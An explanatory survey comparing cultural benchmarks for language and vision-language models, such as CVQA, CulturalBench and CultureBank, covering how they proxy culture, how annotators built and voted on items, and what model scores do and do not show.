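# Cultural benchmarks for language and multimodal models: CVQA, CulturalBench, CultureBank and related datasets compared

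## What a cultural benchmark is and what it uses in place of culture

A cultural benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to try to measure what an AI model knows about particular cultures. The questions cover topics such as food, greetings, festivals and local landmarks. The models tested are either large language models (LLMs), which work with text, or vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. People build these tests because they suspect that models serve some parts of the world better than others, and early studies mostly supported this. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) surveyed some 90 papers from 2020 to 2024. Almost all the studies that compared regions or languages found that models leaned towards Western culture or English, or did better on them.

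A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a question and its accepted answer. In one item from *CulturalBench* by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a set of text questions first released in October 2024, the question is how people in Malaysia should give or receive things to show respect. The accepted answer is with the right hand or both hands. The item also has three distractors, or wrong options meant to be plausible: using the left hand, nodding while avoiding hand contact, and gently tossing the thing to the other person. The choice of distractors matters a good deal. Tossing is unlikely to look respectful anywhere, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about Malaysia. CulturalBench also has a second item on the same custom with partly different distractors, so a model can earn credit twice for one piece of knowledge.

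Some benchmarks test visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a text question about a picture. The best-known cultural version is CVQA, by Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), which has 10,374 questions about 5,239 images. Each question has one correct answer and three distractors, and the annotators were told to write questions that nobody could answer without looking at the picture.

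A knowledge base is a structured collection of statements. It becomes a test only when somebody adds questions and a scoring rule. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 23,000 statements about customs from comments on TikTok and Reddit, and built a test from part of the TikTok material. A language model turned each statement in that part into a short scenario with a question. The model under test gave a free-form answer, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer contained the original statement. The test portion has only 1,169 of the statements, so CultureBank is a smaller test than CVQA, which has 10,374 questions.

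### Translated tests and value surveys

A multilingual test is not necessarily a cultural benchmark. Many are translations of English tests such as MMLU, a widely used set of questions across 57 subjects. A question on American history translated into Javanese can show whether a model reads Javanese, but it is still about American history. Romero and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier multilingual visual question answering (VQA) sets, which often paired translated text with the original Western-centred images. For their own dataset, CVQA, annotators chose pictures from their own surroundings, wrote the questions in the local language and then translated them into English.

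Each item in a cultural benchmark has an accepted answer, unlike the questions in value surveys such as the World Values Survey, which collect people's attitudes. When researchers put survey questions to a model, they compare its replies with what people in a country said. The model's replies can be close to those from one country and far from those from another without being wrong.

The line between tests of fact and tests of values is not sharp. In NormAd, a dataset of everyday etiquette scenarios from 75 countries, a model has to judge whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable. Each scenario has a right answer, but the judgement seems to be a matter of attitude. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) so groups NormAd with tests of values.

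### Proxies for culture

No dataset measures culture directly. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that none of the papers in their survey explicitly defined culture, so what the researchers meant by it can only be inferred from the data they chose. The survey's term for such data is a "proxy" for culture, the measurable thing that a dataset uses in its place. Adilazuarda and colleagues think this is a sensible strategy because a single workable definition of culture is hard to find, but they want researchers to state which facet of culture a dataset represents.

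The survey distinguishes between demographic and semantic proxies. A demographic proxy identifies whose culture is being studied, by country, language, religion, age or another group trait. A semantic proxy identifies which part of life the questions cover, such as food, kinship or etiquette. Any study involves both. For example, a test on the festivals of one country uses the country as its demographic proxy and festivals as its semantic proxy. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as the demographic proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both. Other traits were much rarer. According to the survey, the choice of traits follows Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, gets little attention.

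The main datasets differ most in the demographic proxy.

CVQA divides its questions into 39 country-language pairs. Mexico and Spain count separately although they share a language, and Indonesia appears several times, with languages including Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau. Romero and colleagues state that they use common knowledge as a proxy for culture, meaning the knowledge people in a region generally share about local dishes, history, places and so on.

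CulturalBench gives each item a single label, either a country or a region such as Hong Kong. This is simple, but it hides differences within a country. For example, an item about how a young Yoruba man greets his grandfather counts towards Nigeria, although the Yoruba are one of many peoples there and a Nigerian from elsewhere in the country might well get it wrong.

In CultureBank, the unit is whatever group a commenter names. Some groups are nationalities, but Shi and colleagues also list Californians, Asian Americans and international students. The TikTok part has 730 groups and the Reddit part 1,850. This is closer to how people talk about themselves and each other, but the groups overlap (every Californian custom is in some sense also an American one), so scores are harder to compare between groups than between countries.

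A model's "score on Indonesia" would mean something different in each of the three datasets. In CVQA it would be an average over several language communities, in CulturalBench a result on questions labeled Indonesia, and in CultureBank a result on statements in which someone online mentioned Indonesians.

One response is to use a finer proxy. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for East and Southeast Asia, describes its users by region, identity, gender and age, for example a Chinese Christian woman in Singapore between 18 and 34. These descriptions are still proxies for culture. In one scenario, this woman is hosting a guest, and the expected reasoning is that a mention of Kelantan, a state in Malaysia, makes the guest probably Malay, so more likely to be Muslim and likely to prefer halal food. Each step is a reasonable guess based on a group but could be wrong about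 this guest.

### Four ways of framing culture

Two datasets can cover the same country and topic and still test quite different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues read 20 benchmarks closely and sorted them into four framings of culture. A custom from Singapore helps explain these framings. At hawker centres there, which are large halls of food stalls, people often reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on the table while they queue.

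- **Knowledge.** Culture is a stock of facts, traditions and symbols that one can recall. A test in this framing would ask what the packet of tissues means.
- **Preference.** Culture is a set of shared moral, social or political attitudes. Here the question might be whether it is fair to hold a seat this way when the hall is full.
- **Performance**, which the authors also call dynamics. Culture is something people do in a particular situation, with particular others. A test might put the model in the place of a visitor who has sat down next to a packet whose owner has just come back.
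- **Bias.** Culture appears through stereotypes, and the aim is to reduce harm. One would check whether a model describes Singaporeans as selfish when it writes about the custom.

In this scheme, CulturalBench falls under knowledge, NormAd under preference, and BLEnD, a dataset about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, under both knowledge and performance. The authors conclude that most prominent benchmarks cover only knowledge and preference, and they identify six recurring faults, including treating countries as cultures.

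The four framings are useful, but the way the benchmarks are sorted into them deserves some caution. The authors picked the 20 benchmarks by hand and do not claim that the sample is representative. CoCo-LM, one of their examples of the performance framing, also looks out of place, because the work they cite for it is a 2021 paper on a method for pretraining language models. Removing it would, if anything, strengthen their conclusion, since even fewer benchmarks would then treat culture as something people enact.

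The scheme includes VL-BiasBench, a test of bias in vision-language models, but not CVQA or similar sets of questions about local pictures. In an earlier version of the paper, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain that they left these out on purpose because cultural images would need a separate analysis. By the definitions above, CVQA still fits under knowledge, as does CulturalVQA, a set of questions about pictures of food, clothing and rituals from 11 countries. So does GIMMICK, a benchmark with several tasks on pictures and text.

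CultureBank, which is also not among the 20, is harder to classify. Its scenarios lean towards testing performance, since the model has to advise someone in a situation. But the score depends on whether the answer includes one particular statement, so knowledge seems the better label. None of the main datasets is mainly a test of bias.

### One custom in three forms

The tissue packet example also shows how much an item's form changes the task. The three versions below imitate each dataset's style and are not quotations.

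An item in CulturalBench's style is a short text question, such as "What do people in Singapore commonly leave on a table at a hawker centre to reserve a seat?" The options might be a packet of tissues, a pair of chopsticks, a coin and a handwritten name card. The question gives the place, the setting and the purpose, so the model only has to pick the object. A model trained on a travel guide to Singapore will probably pick correctly.

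A CVQA-style item could pair a photograph of an empty table with a packet of tissues on it with the question of what the object on the table means to other customers. The correct option is that somebody has taken the seat. Distractors could be that the tissues are free, that the table needs cleaning, or that the stall has closed. The question cannot mention reserving, or the picture would be unnecessary. The model has to recognise the packet and know the custom, so a wrong answer alone does not show which of the two went wrong. The item's writer would also have to file it under a country-language pair, such as Singapore-Malay or Singapore-Tamil, although the custom belongs to no single language group.

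CultureBank's unit is the cultural descriptor, a structured record of who does what in which setting. Leaving out a few of its fields, a descriptor of the custom could look like this:

- Cultural group: Singaporeans
- Context: at hawker centres, at busy times
- Goal: to reserve a seat
- Actor: customers
- Recipient: other customers
- Actor's behaviour: leave a packet of tissues on the table
- Recipient's behaviour: leave the seat free
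- Agreement: 0.8

The last field, the agreement level, is the share of comments behind the descriptor that agree with it. With ten comments, 0.8 would mean that eight people confirmed the custom and two did not. The other two forms cannot record this kind of disagreement.

To turn the descriptor into a test, one might invent a tourist who is eating alone and wants to know how to keep a seat while queuing. A model that suggests asking a neighbour to watch the table has given decent advice but would still score badly because it didn't mention tissues. The same can happen with the real data. Shi and colleagues show a descriptor according to which people in Japan do not tip, and the question generated from it is which gesture expresses thanks in Japan. A bow is a good answer, but it has nothing to do with tipping. Human annotators who checked the generated questions found 86% of them properly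 grounded in the original descriptor.

Anthropologists would call all three versions thin. Adilazuarda and colleagues explain that a thin description reports what a group does as an outsider sees it, while a thick description adds the group's own account of the situation and of why they act as they do. CultureBank's field for the goal makes its descriptions slightly thicker. A thick description of the tissue packet would have to explain why strangers respect a claim made with something that costs a few cents, when nobody is there to defend it.

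### The main datasets

Figures for these datasets vary between versions and papers. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues report 28 countries and 26 languages for CVQA, while Romero and colleagues report 30 and 31. The table uses Romero and colleagues' figures for CVQA and the October 2024 release of CulturalBench.

| Dataset | Year | Input | Unit that stands for a culture | Size, places and languages | What the model has to do |
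|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | 2024 | Picture and text | Country-language pair | 10,374 questions; 30 countries; 31 languages, each question also in English | Pick one of four options |
| CulturalBench | 2024 | Text | Country or region | 1,227 questions; 45 countries and regions; English | Pick one of four options, or judge each option true or false |
| CultureBank | 2024 | Text | Group named in a comment | 11,754 descriptors from TikTok and 11,236 from Reddit, with 1,169 of the TikTok ones for testing; English | Answer freely; GPT-4 grades the answer |
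| BLEnD | 2024 | Text | Country or region | 16 countries and regions; 13 languages | Give a short answer, or pick an option |
| CulturalVQA | 2024 | Picture and text | Country | 11 countries; English | Give a short answer about the picture |
| NormAd | 2025 | Text | Country | 75 countries; English | Judge whether behaviour in a scenario is acceptable |
| GIMMICK | 2025 | Picture and text | Country | Several tasks, with countries from around the world | Varies with the task |

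## Questions about local pictures: CVQA and other image benchmarks

A question about a picture tests cultural knowledge only if answering it requires both the picture and something that people in the place generally know. Romero and colleagues explain the first requirement to CVQA's annotators with the example of the Mama Negra, a festival in Ecuador. "In which month is this celebration held?" is a good question to ask about a photograph of the festival, because one has to recognise the celebration to answer it. If the question named the festival, anyone who had read about it could answer without looking at the photograph.

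The second condition is harder to define, because somebody has to decide what people generally know. For *CUS-QA*, a dataset on Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a rule of thumb that at least about 10,000 people in the country should know the fact, while most people abroad should not. They later removed 22% of the questions, for example because the fact was world-famous or too obscure. CVQA's annotators had no such threshold, only the instruction that questions should be culturally relevant.

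Translated questions about Western pictures can meet the first condition but not the second. Pictures from more places do not solve the problem by themselves. MaXM, a multilingual dataset from 2023, uses captioned images from 36 regions. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) sorted a sample of MaXM's English questions and found that 43% were about the general scene, 20% were yes/no questions and 20% asked for a count. The rest were about positions and colours.

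### How annotators built CVQA

A small team of fluent speakers who knew the place well worked on each country-language pair. They first chose pictures that fitted one of ten categories. Romero and colleagues strongly recommended the annotators' own photographs to avoid data leakage. *Cultural awareness in AI*, from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the core authors work, explains that a model looks better than it is if it has already seen the test material in training. A photo from somebody's phone is unlikely to be in the training data. But few people have their own pictures of politicians or distant landmarks, so annotators could also use openly licensed images from sites such as Wikimedia Commons and Flickr. They blurred private faces, number plates and any text that gave the answer away.

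The annotators then wrote one to three questions per picture. Each question had to make sense without the answer options, which ruled out asking which song a musician does not perform, since nobody can answer that before seeing the list. Romero and colleagues also told annotators to avoid "Where is this monument located?", because a city, a province and a country would all be correct. They allowed simple naming questions but encouraged harder ones that involve counting, several steps of reasoning or local common sense.

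Finally, another annotator from the same pair checked each entry and could edit it, comment on it or approve it. This validator was asked to look for faults such as typos, questions with no cultural content and questions answerable without the image. One person therefore judged whether each question needed the image. This was difficult because the validator could see the picture and the correct answer, which makes it hard to imagine what someone could guess without them.

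Each of the 39 pairs has at least 200 questions, and the average is 266. With 200 questions, chance can shift a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction, so small differences between pairs aren't reliable.

Seven of the ten categories come from OK-VQA, an English dataset of picture questions that need outside knowledge. Romero and colleagues split another OK-VQA category into geography and tradition, and added one for public figures and pop culture. They did not require the teams to fill the categories evenly. Food has the most personal photos, and pop culture has the fewest.

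### What the 2024 scores show

Romero and colleagues tested eight models on CVQA in 2024. Random guessing would score 25%. On the English questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75.4% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 66.9%. The best open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 49.6%, and the other open models ranged from 31.3% to 49.0%.

LLaVA did far better on VQAv2, a standard English dataset of questions about everyday photographs, scoring 78.5%. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that culturally specific questions are hard. They probably are, but LLaVA's developers had trained it on questions from VQAv2, so part of the gap comes from that training.

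The breakdown by category covers only the open models, because results from closed models could not be reproduced. These are the English scores of the two best open models.

| Category | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | InstructBLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People and everyday life | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Plants and animals | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Objects, materials and clothing | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| Sports and recreation | 50.7 | 50.5 |
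| Vehicles and transportation | 50.6 | 55.0 |
| Tradition, art and history | 50.4 | 47.9 |
| Brands and products | 49.9 | 48.4 |
| Geography, buildings and landmarks | 47.1 | 45.3 |
| Cooking and food | 45.4 | 44.4 |
| Public figures and pop culture | 44.5 | 45.1 |

Romero and colleagues suggest that models do best on questions about everyday life because training data contain so many pictures of ordinary human activity. Another possible reason is that these questions need less local knowledge. One sample item from Indonesia shows people washing and asks what they are doing. The accepted answer is ablution, the washing before Muslim prayer, which a Moroccan or a Turk would recognise just as easily. Questions about food often ask for the name of a dish, which is hard to work out from a general understanding of the picture.

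Comparing results on personal photos and web images gives only limited evidence about leakage. LLaVA scored 48.8% on the annotators' own photos and 49.7% on web images, while CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, scored 41.2% and 43.1%. Two of the other open models did slightly better on the personal photos. If leakage had inflated the scores, we would expect a clearer gap. But the two sets of pictures also differ in subject, with more food in one and more celebrities in the other, and the comparison did not include GPT-4o. Personal photos also offer less protection against leakage now, because publishing the dataset put them online.

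Naming the country in the prompt made little difference. LLaVA gained 1.3 points in English, while one version of the model mBLIP lost 2.8. I would not conclude from this that location is useless to a model.

In *GIMMICK* (2025), where models answer picture questions in their own words, naming the country added two to five points for small models and seven to thirteen for proprietary ones. CVQA's answer options may already reveal the place, and the small models in the CVQA comparison may have been too weak to use the country name.

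Romero and colleagues warn that comparisons between countries may be unfair, because some teams mostly wrote naming questions while others asked for deeper knowledge. They also note that the dataset has no English-speaking baseline, such as questions about the United States. Grouping by country hides differences between cities and age groups, and the dataset is too small to train on.

### Newer models

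The newer CVQA scores are mostly for small open models. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) built 22 million training questions about people, places and objects listed in Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. They trained CulturalPangea, a model with about seven billion parameters, on a large sample of these questions. It scored 59.1% on CVQA, compared with 56.9% for the model they started from. These results cover 31 pairs, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2024 ones. Many of the training pictures came from Wikimedia Commons, which CVQA's annotators also used, so some pictures may be in both sets.

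Developers do not seem to have published CVQA scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest substitute is *PUMA* (August 2026), a benchmark of Polish pictures and documents. Scores on it have risen quickly across three Anthropic models, from 52.2 out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 78.0 for Claude Fable 5. On the three parts that use pictures, Fable 5 scored between 62 and 85.

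Poland is a large and well-documented country, and results for other places can be very different. In the open-ended part of *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of picture questions from Africa, the Gemini model tested got 59% for Kikuyu in Kenya but only 17% for Hausa in Nigeria. Libovický and colleagues found in 2025 that the best open-weight models correctly answered fewer than 30% of their picture questions. Neither test gave answer options, which makes them harder than CVQA wherever the questions come from. LLaVA's CVQA score fell to 30% when Romero and colleagues withheld the options.

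### Hard cases

Whether a question requires cultural knowledge can depend on the picture as well as the wording. One of the more complex examples from Romero and colleagues asks for the colour of the t-shirt worn by the youngest member of a group. Answering it for a family photograph requires looking at the picture but takes no cultural knowledge, since a visitor from anywhere can see who is youngest. If the group is a pop band, one may have to know the members' ages, which makes the question a reasonable test of local pop culture.

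The guidelines also contain sample items that Romero and colleagues list as acceptable. Several of them look doubtful.

| Sample item | Accepted answer | Does it need the picture? | Does it need local knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: the material of a bowl | Stone | Yes | Hardly, if the stone is visible |
| Indonesia: the year of a photo of a flag-hoisting squad | 2015 | Yes | Knowing the squad is not enough |
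| Ecuador: the name of "this monument located in Quito" | The Virgin of El Panecillo | Not for someone who knows Quito | Yes |
| Philippines: when people usually sell a rice cake | Christmas season | Probably not | A little |
| Indonesia, in Sundanese: the province a tool comes from | West Java | Probably not | A little |

An Indonesian may well recognise the squad and know what it does, but still have no obvious way to tell whether the photo was taken in 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2023. Answering this question requires the picture and some outside information, but not the shared knowledge that CVQA is meant to measure.

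The other problem is guessing. For the rice cake, the distractors are Independence Day, Labor Day and National Heroes Day, so Christmas is the most plausible guess. The question about the tool is in Sundanese, and most Sundanese speakers live in West Java, so anyone who recognises the language has a good chance of picking the right province. The English version doesn't contain this clue, so the same item can meet the first condition in one language and fail it in another.

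These examples were there to teach annotators, and they do not show how common such faults are among the 10,374 questions.

### Answering without the picture

The usual way to measure the problem is to remove the pictures and see how far the score falls. Researchers have done this since the early days of visual question answering. *VQA* (2015), which introduced one of the first large datasets, analyzed how often common sense was enough to answer the questions. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a model that ignored the pictures got 17.15% of the answers right, and the best model that used them got 19.43%. People who had to answer without looking got 7.86%, so the model had picked up patterns in the questions that people did not use.

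Only one result of this kind seems to have been published for CVQA, and it concerns a small, unfinished model. In Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision*, a text-only model with 3.35 billion parameters scored 25.6% without the pictures, which is practically chance level. After the developers added an image encoder and trained the model to use it, the score rose to 45.5%, so the pictures clearly mattered to this model.

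A stronger model could still do much better without the images. Guessing the monument in Quito, for instance, requires some knowledge of Quito, which a small model may lack. CVQA describes itself as "partly language-solvable" but doesn't say how many items this applies to.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives results for stronger models on a different benchmark, which includes medical images. Five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions without the pictures, and at least one of the five was right on 46% of them. That standard is easy to meet, because five independent random guesses on a question with four options would include the right answer 76% of the time. For CVQA, a more useful figure would be each strong model's individual score without the pictures, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

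Removing the images from *IndicVisionBench* (2025), another cultural dataset, which covers India, lowered accuracy substantially, most of all where models had to write short answers. This suggests that its questions do depend on the images. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), on a Polish benchmark, describes a second check, which keeps the picture and the options but removes the question. On CVQA, this would catch items in which only one of the four options matches anything in the photograph.

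A question that needs the picture may need only a small part of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested open models on general benchmarks, where accuracy fell to near chance without an image. But on yes/no questions about the objects in a picture, two of the models lost only about three points when they deleted three quarters of the pieces into which a model divides the image. On a cultural question, a model might be able to identify the region from a temple roof or the script on a sign, then infer the answer from the options.

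There is some evidence that models rely on such clues, although a model that knows a dish should recognise it next to any flag. Irawan (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, added flags and landmarks to pictures of 243 cultural items from 57 countries, and all 14 models tested did worse.

### CulturalVQA and its open answers

CulturalVQA, the 2024 dataset by Awal and colleagues, differs from CVQA in where the pictures come from and in how models answer. The researchers took pictures from the web pages linked in a collection of 1.1 million statements about cultures, then used software to filter out those that did not fit the text. Annotators from 11 countries skipped another fifth of the pictures as irrelevant or unfamiliar. For the rest, they wrote questions that should be easy for people from their own culture and hard for outsiders.

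The questions have no answer options. Annotators wrote one to five short answers for each question and used local terms where these exist, such as "naan" instead of "Indian bread". The dataset has 2,378 questions, 2,328 pictures and 7,206 answers, all in English. The paper reports that 44% of the questions are about traditions and rituals, compared with 13% in CVQA. However, the pictures all come from English-language websites, which limits coverage and increases the risk of leakage.

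GPT-4 graded each model's answers against the annotators' answers. Its grades agreed with human judgement 73% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. In 2024, GPT-4o had the highest average at 61.4%, followed by Gemini at 53.0% and Claude 3.5 at 51.7%. The best open model, InternVL 1.5, scored 46.2%. GPT-4o's results ranged from 43% for Nigeria to 76% for Brazil.

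Awal and colleagues also estimated human performance by comparing each annotator's answer with those of the others. GPT-4o scored higher on Iran (57%) than on Rwanda (46%), but it trailed people by more on Iran. The human score was over 80% for Iran and 56% for Rwanda, so the model was more than 20 points behind on Iran and about 10 behind on Rwanda. Awal and colleagues attribute the low human scores for Rwanda and Nigeria partly to cultural diversity within those countries. CVQA has no comparable human score, so a low result on one of its country-language pairs could be due to either the model or the questions.

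The dataset also comes with a better check of the first condition. Awal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question alone, then the question with the country, and then the question with labels for the picture from Google Lens, an image-recognition tool. The country and the labels both helped, but even with the labels the model did much worse than a version that saw the picture. Brazil was an exception, where the labels worked very well, probably because many of its questions only need a rough idea of what is in the picture.

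Some individual questions can still be answered without the picture, the same fault as naming the Mama Negra. One of the paper's examples asks which instrument a woman is using to prepare Ethiopian coffee. The answer is a jebena, the traditional Ethiopian coffee pot, and a reader who knows the word does not need to see the woman.

### Failing to see and failing to know

A model that gets a picture question wrong may have failed to recognise the object or may not have known the fact. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, point out that neither CVQA nor CulturalVQA can separate the two, because their questions have no text-only versions. The researchers' own benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 images of 1,090 cultural concepts and tests the same fact with a text question and a picture question. A text question might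 ask in which region people commonly play the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, at weddings. The picture version shows the instrument and refers to it only as "this wind instrument". CVQA's guidelines forbid questions like the text version, but CulturalBind uses them as a control.

All 11 models did worse with the picture. GPT-5.2 fell from 67.7% to 40.2%, and the others lost between 8 and 19 points. GPT-5.2 also gave correct short descriptions of 90.5% of the concepts from their names, but scored 44.6% when it had to identify them in pictures. Increasing model size improved description more than recognition. From the smallest to the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, the description score rose by about 29 points and the recognition score by 11.

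The size of these gaps calls for caution, partly because describing something in general terms is easier than finding its exact name. Nikandrou and colleagues also removed picture questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, which probably made GPT-5.2's drop look larger. But the other models show the same pattern, so a low CVQA score on Mongolian food, for example, does not necessarily mean that a model has never learned about it.

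Other datasets separate the two abilities differently. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) has text, picture and spoken versions of the same questions for eight Asian countries. *CultureVLM* (2025) covers 188 countries with separate questions for recognition and background knowledge, but GPT-4o wrote the knowledge questions, whereas local people wrote CVQA's. Pictures can also make questions easier. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), models scored about 70% with pictures and 52–54% with text alone.

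### Comics in place of photographs

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture in a Frame* that photographs make the task too easy because each usually shows only one culture. Their benchmark, C3B, uses comics, which can combine several cultures in one frame. Of its 2,220 images, 1,023 are machine-generated and 1,197 come from Japanese comics. For the generated images, a model must name the cultures in the scene, list the objects typical of them and say whether any of these conflict. For the Japanese comics, it must translate the dialogue.

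Several of the 11 open models tested did very poorly on this task. InternLM-XC2.5 named the cultures correctly for 46% of the images, and LLaVA-1.5 picked the right list of objects for only 3%. These scores are hard to interpret as measures of cultural knowledge. Song and colleagues count any image with two distinct cultures as a conflict, even though two cultures can appear together without conflict, as in a Japanese restaurant in Lima. The generated scenes may also show well-known symbols more than everyday life.

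C3B's total of 18,789 questions is also a misleading measure of its size. Of these, 16,743 (89%) are translations, and a model could probably translate much of the dialogue without looking at the comic.

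## Answers that local people agree on: CulturalBench and BLEnD

In CVQA, one colleague of the question's writer checks each answer. CulturalBench and BLEnD ask five local people about every question and use their agreement to decide what is correct. The reasoning is that insiders, meaning people the researchers accept as able to speak for a culture, know its everyday practices and will rarely make the same mistake if they answer independently. An answer that most of them choose is therefore probably right for that culture.

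The argument is strongest for conventions. If nearly everyone in Malaysia gives things with the right hand, that is the custom there, and the obvious way to find out is to ask Malaysians. The argument is weaker for facts that most people could get wrong, such as the age of a festival, and for things that change. *CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the pilot study for CulturalBench, includes a question about what the Chinese government does when a couple has a second child. The accepted answer is that it pays no bonus and imposes no penalty. In 2025 China announced a national childcare subsidy, which makes the cash bonus option more plausible.

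Local people also don't know everything about their own culture. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) let annotators reply that they did not know the answer, and about one per question did so on average. This average ranged from 0.42 in South Korea to 1.91 in Northern Nigeria, and questions about sports and holidays received the most such replies.

The most doubtful premise is that the voters are independent. People who fill in a form separately cannot copy each other, but they may all come from the same city or repeat the same cliché about their country, and adding more voters does not remove a mistake that everybody shares.

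### From a draft to a vote

Each CulturalBench question starts from something the writer has seen or done. In Chiu and colleagues' worked example, the writer describes the tissue packet custom from Singapore in one sentence, and an AI helper turns it into a question with four options: a tissue packet, a wallet, sunglasses and a book. The writer corrects the draft and then puts the question to a model, aiming for a wrong answer. In the example, the model wrongly picks the sunglasses. If a model answers correctly, the writer revises the question and tries again, and the platform suggests changes such as turning the question into a negative.

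For the current version, people wrote over 3,600 questions in this way, and the researchers cut them to just over 3,000. Five annotators per country or region, selected by nationality and by where they grew up, then voted on each question. They could choose several options, or say that they didn't know or that no option was correct. Chiu and colleagues kept a question if at least four of the five annotators chose the same option, which left 1,696 questions. The first version, from October 2024, kept 1,227 of 2,486.

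The vote therefore removed over 40% of the questions in the current version and about half of those in the first, even though someone had written each question from personal knowledge of the culture. Some of the rejected questions were probably just badly worded, since revising a question until it confuses a model can also make it confusing to people.

Other questions fail because only part of a country knows the custom. Voters from England, for instance, may not be able to answer a question about Wales. For the United Kingdom and the United States, Chiu and colleagues gave such questions to a second panel from the group concerned. They could not do this for most other countries because the recruitment platform had no finer categories for selecting participants, so a regional custom from Nigeria or Peru has to be known nationally to stay in the benchmark.

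The vote also helps explain why people score 92.4% on the multiple-choice version of the final test. At least four of five voters agreed on every remaining question, so another panel from the same pool would probably score highly too.

Of the 1,696 questions, 1,554 have one right answer and 142 have several. One question with several right answers asks what people in Nepal should avoid doing with their feet. Pointing the soles at other people and wearing shoes inside someone's home are both correct, while crossing one's legs and tapping to music are not. In the first version, models averaged 43.4% on questions with one answer and 25.2% on those with several, while people's scores differed by only 2.2 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on one typical answer, although the benchmark then had only 86 questions with several answers.

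### What four votes out of five mean

Suppose that a share *p* of a country's population would choose a certain option. If the five voters are a random sample and vote independently, all five choose the option with probability *p*⁵. Exactly four choose it with probability 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), because any one of the five can be the person who does not. The chance of reaching the threshold is the sum of the two:

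5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Share of people who would choose the option | Chance of at least four votes out of five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% |

The threshold is good at keeping out minority answers, but it also rejects many majority ones. A custom that 70% of people would confirm has only about a 50% chance of passing, and at 80% about one in four still fails. The remaining questions are mostly about customs that nearly everyone in the country recognises.

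A more serious problem arises when one correct option passes the vote, which keeps the question in the benchmark, but another correct option narrowly fails. Chiu and colleagues mention a question about which utensil Chinese people usually use every day. The most likely answer is chopsticks, but people there also use spoons. If 70% of voters would tick "spoon", it has a 47% chance of getting three votes or fewer. If that happens and "chopsticks" passes, the benchmark treats "spoon" as a wrong answer, although most Chinese people would accept it.

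If every value of *p* is equally likely beforehand, a vote of exactly four out of five leaves an 11% chance that fewer than half of the population agree, and a unanimous vote leaves a chance of under 2%. This starting assumption is arbitrary, and the real risk is probably lower because writers presumably choose customs that they think are common. Still, it would be useful to know which questions passed unanimously.

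All of this assumes that voters are random and independent. Imagine a country split into two equally populated halves, where 90% of northerners and 10% of southerners follow a custom. Half the country follows it, so five random voters would approve it 19% of the time. If all five voters come from one half, and either half is equally likely, the figure rises to 46%, because a northern panel would almost always approve it and a southern one almost never would. For Bangladesh, the recruitment platform had fewer than 30 active annotators, so its five voters can hardly have been a random sample of the country.

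### Questions written to defeat a model

Writing questions to defeat a particular model could put that model at a disadvantage and distort the ranking. Evidence for this comes from other kinds of tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of four English datasets. All the models did worse on the remaining questions, as intended. But their order depended on which model was used as the filter, and a model did especially badly on questions filtered with its own base model. Phang and colleagues also found signs of the same disadvantage, based on less data, in two datasets that people had written to fool a model.

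In one-hour workshops for the CulturalBench pilot, 45 people wrote 252 questions about 34 cultures, trying to find ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo would get wrong. Some of the writers had AI help with drafting and revising, while the others could only test their questions on the model. Chiu and colleagues tracked how scores changed as this second group revised its questions. By the tenth revision, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score had fallen from 49% to 38%. GPT-4 Turbo's fell by almost as much, from 61% to 50%, and Llama-70b's fell by more than either. The group wrote only 113 questions, so the scores for late revisions are probably based on very few questions, but they suggest that the questions became harder in general, not just for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

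GPT-3.5 Turbo still came eighth of the nine models tested, with 39.7% on the full set. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to its role as the target. To find out, similar writers could produce a second set of questions against a different model, and the two rankings could be compared. Chiu and colleagues recommend varying the model, but mainly to make the questions harder for strong models.

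OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest score on the main benchmark in 2024 even though the writing platform used OpenAI's models, so the disadvantage to them can't have been large enough to change the top place. Differences of a few points lower in the ranking are less reliable, particularly between an OpenAI model and a competitor.

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering for difficulty selects too many questions on which human annotators disagree. CulturalBench's five-person vote protects against this by removing contested questions from an initial set of difficult ones, which may be one reason so few survive.

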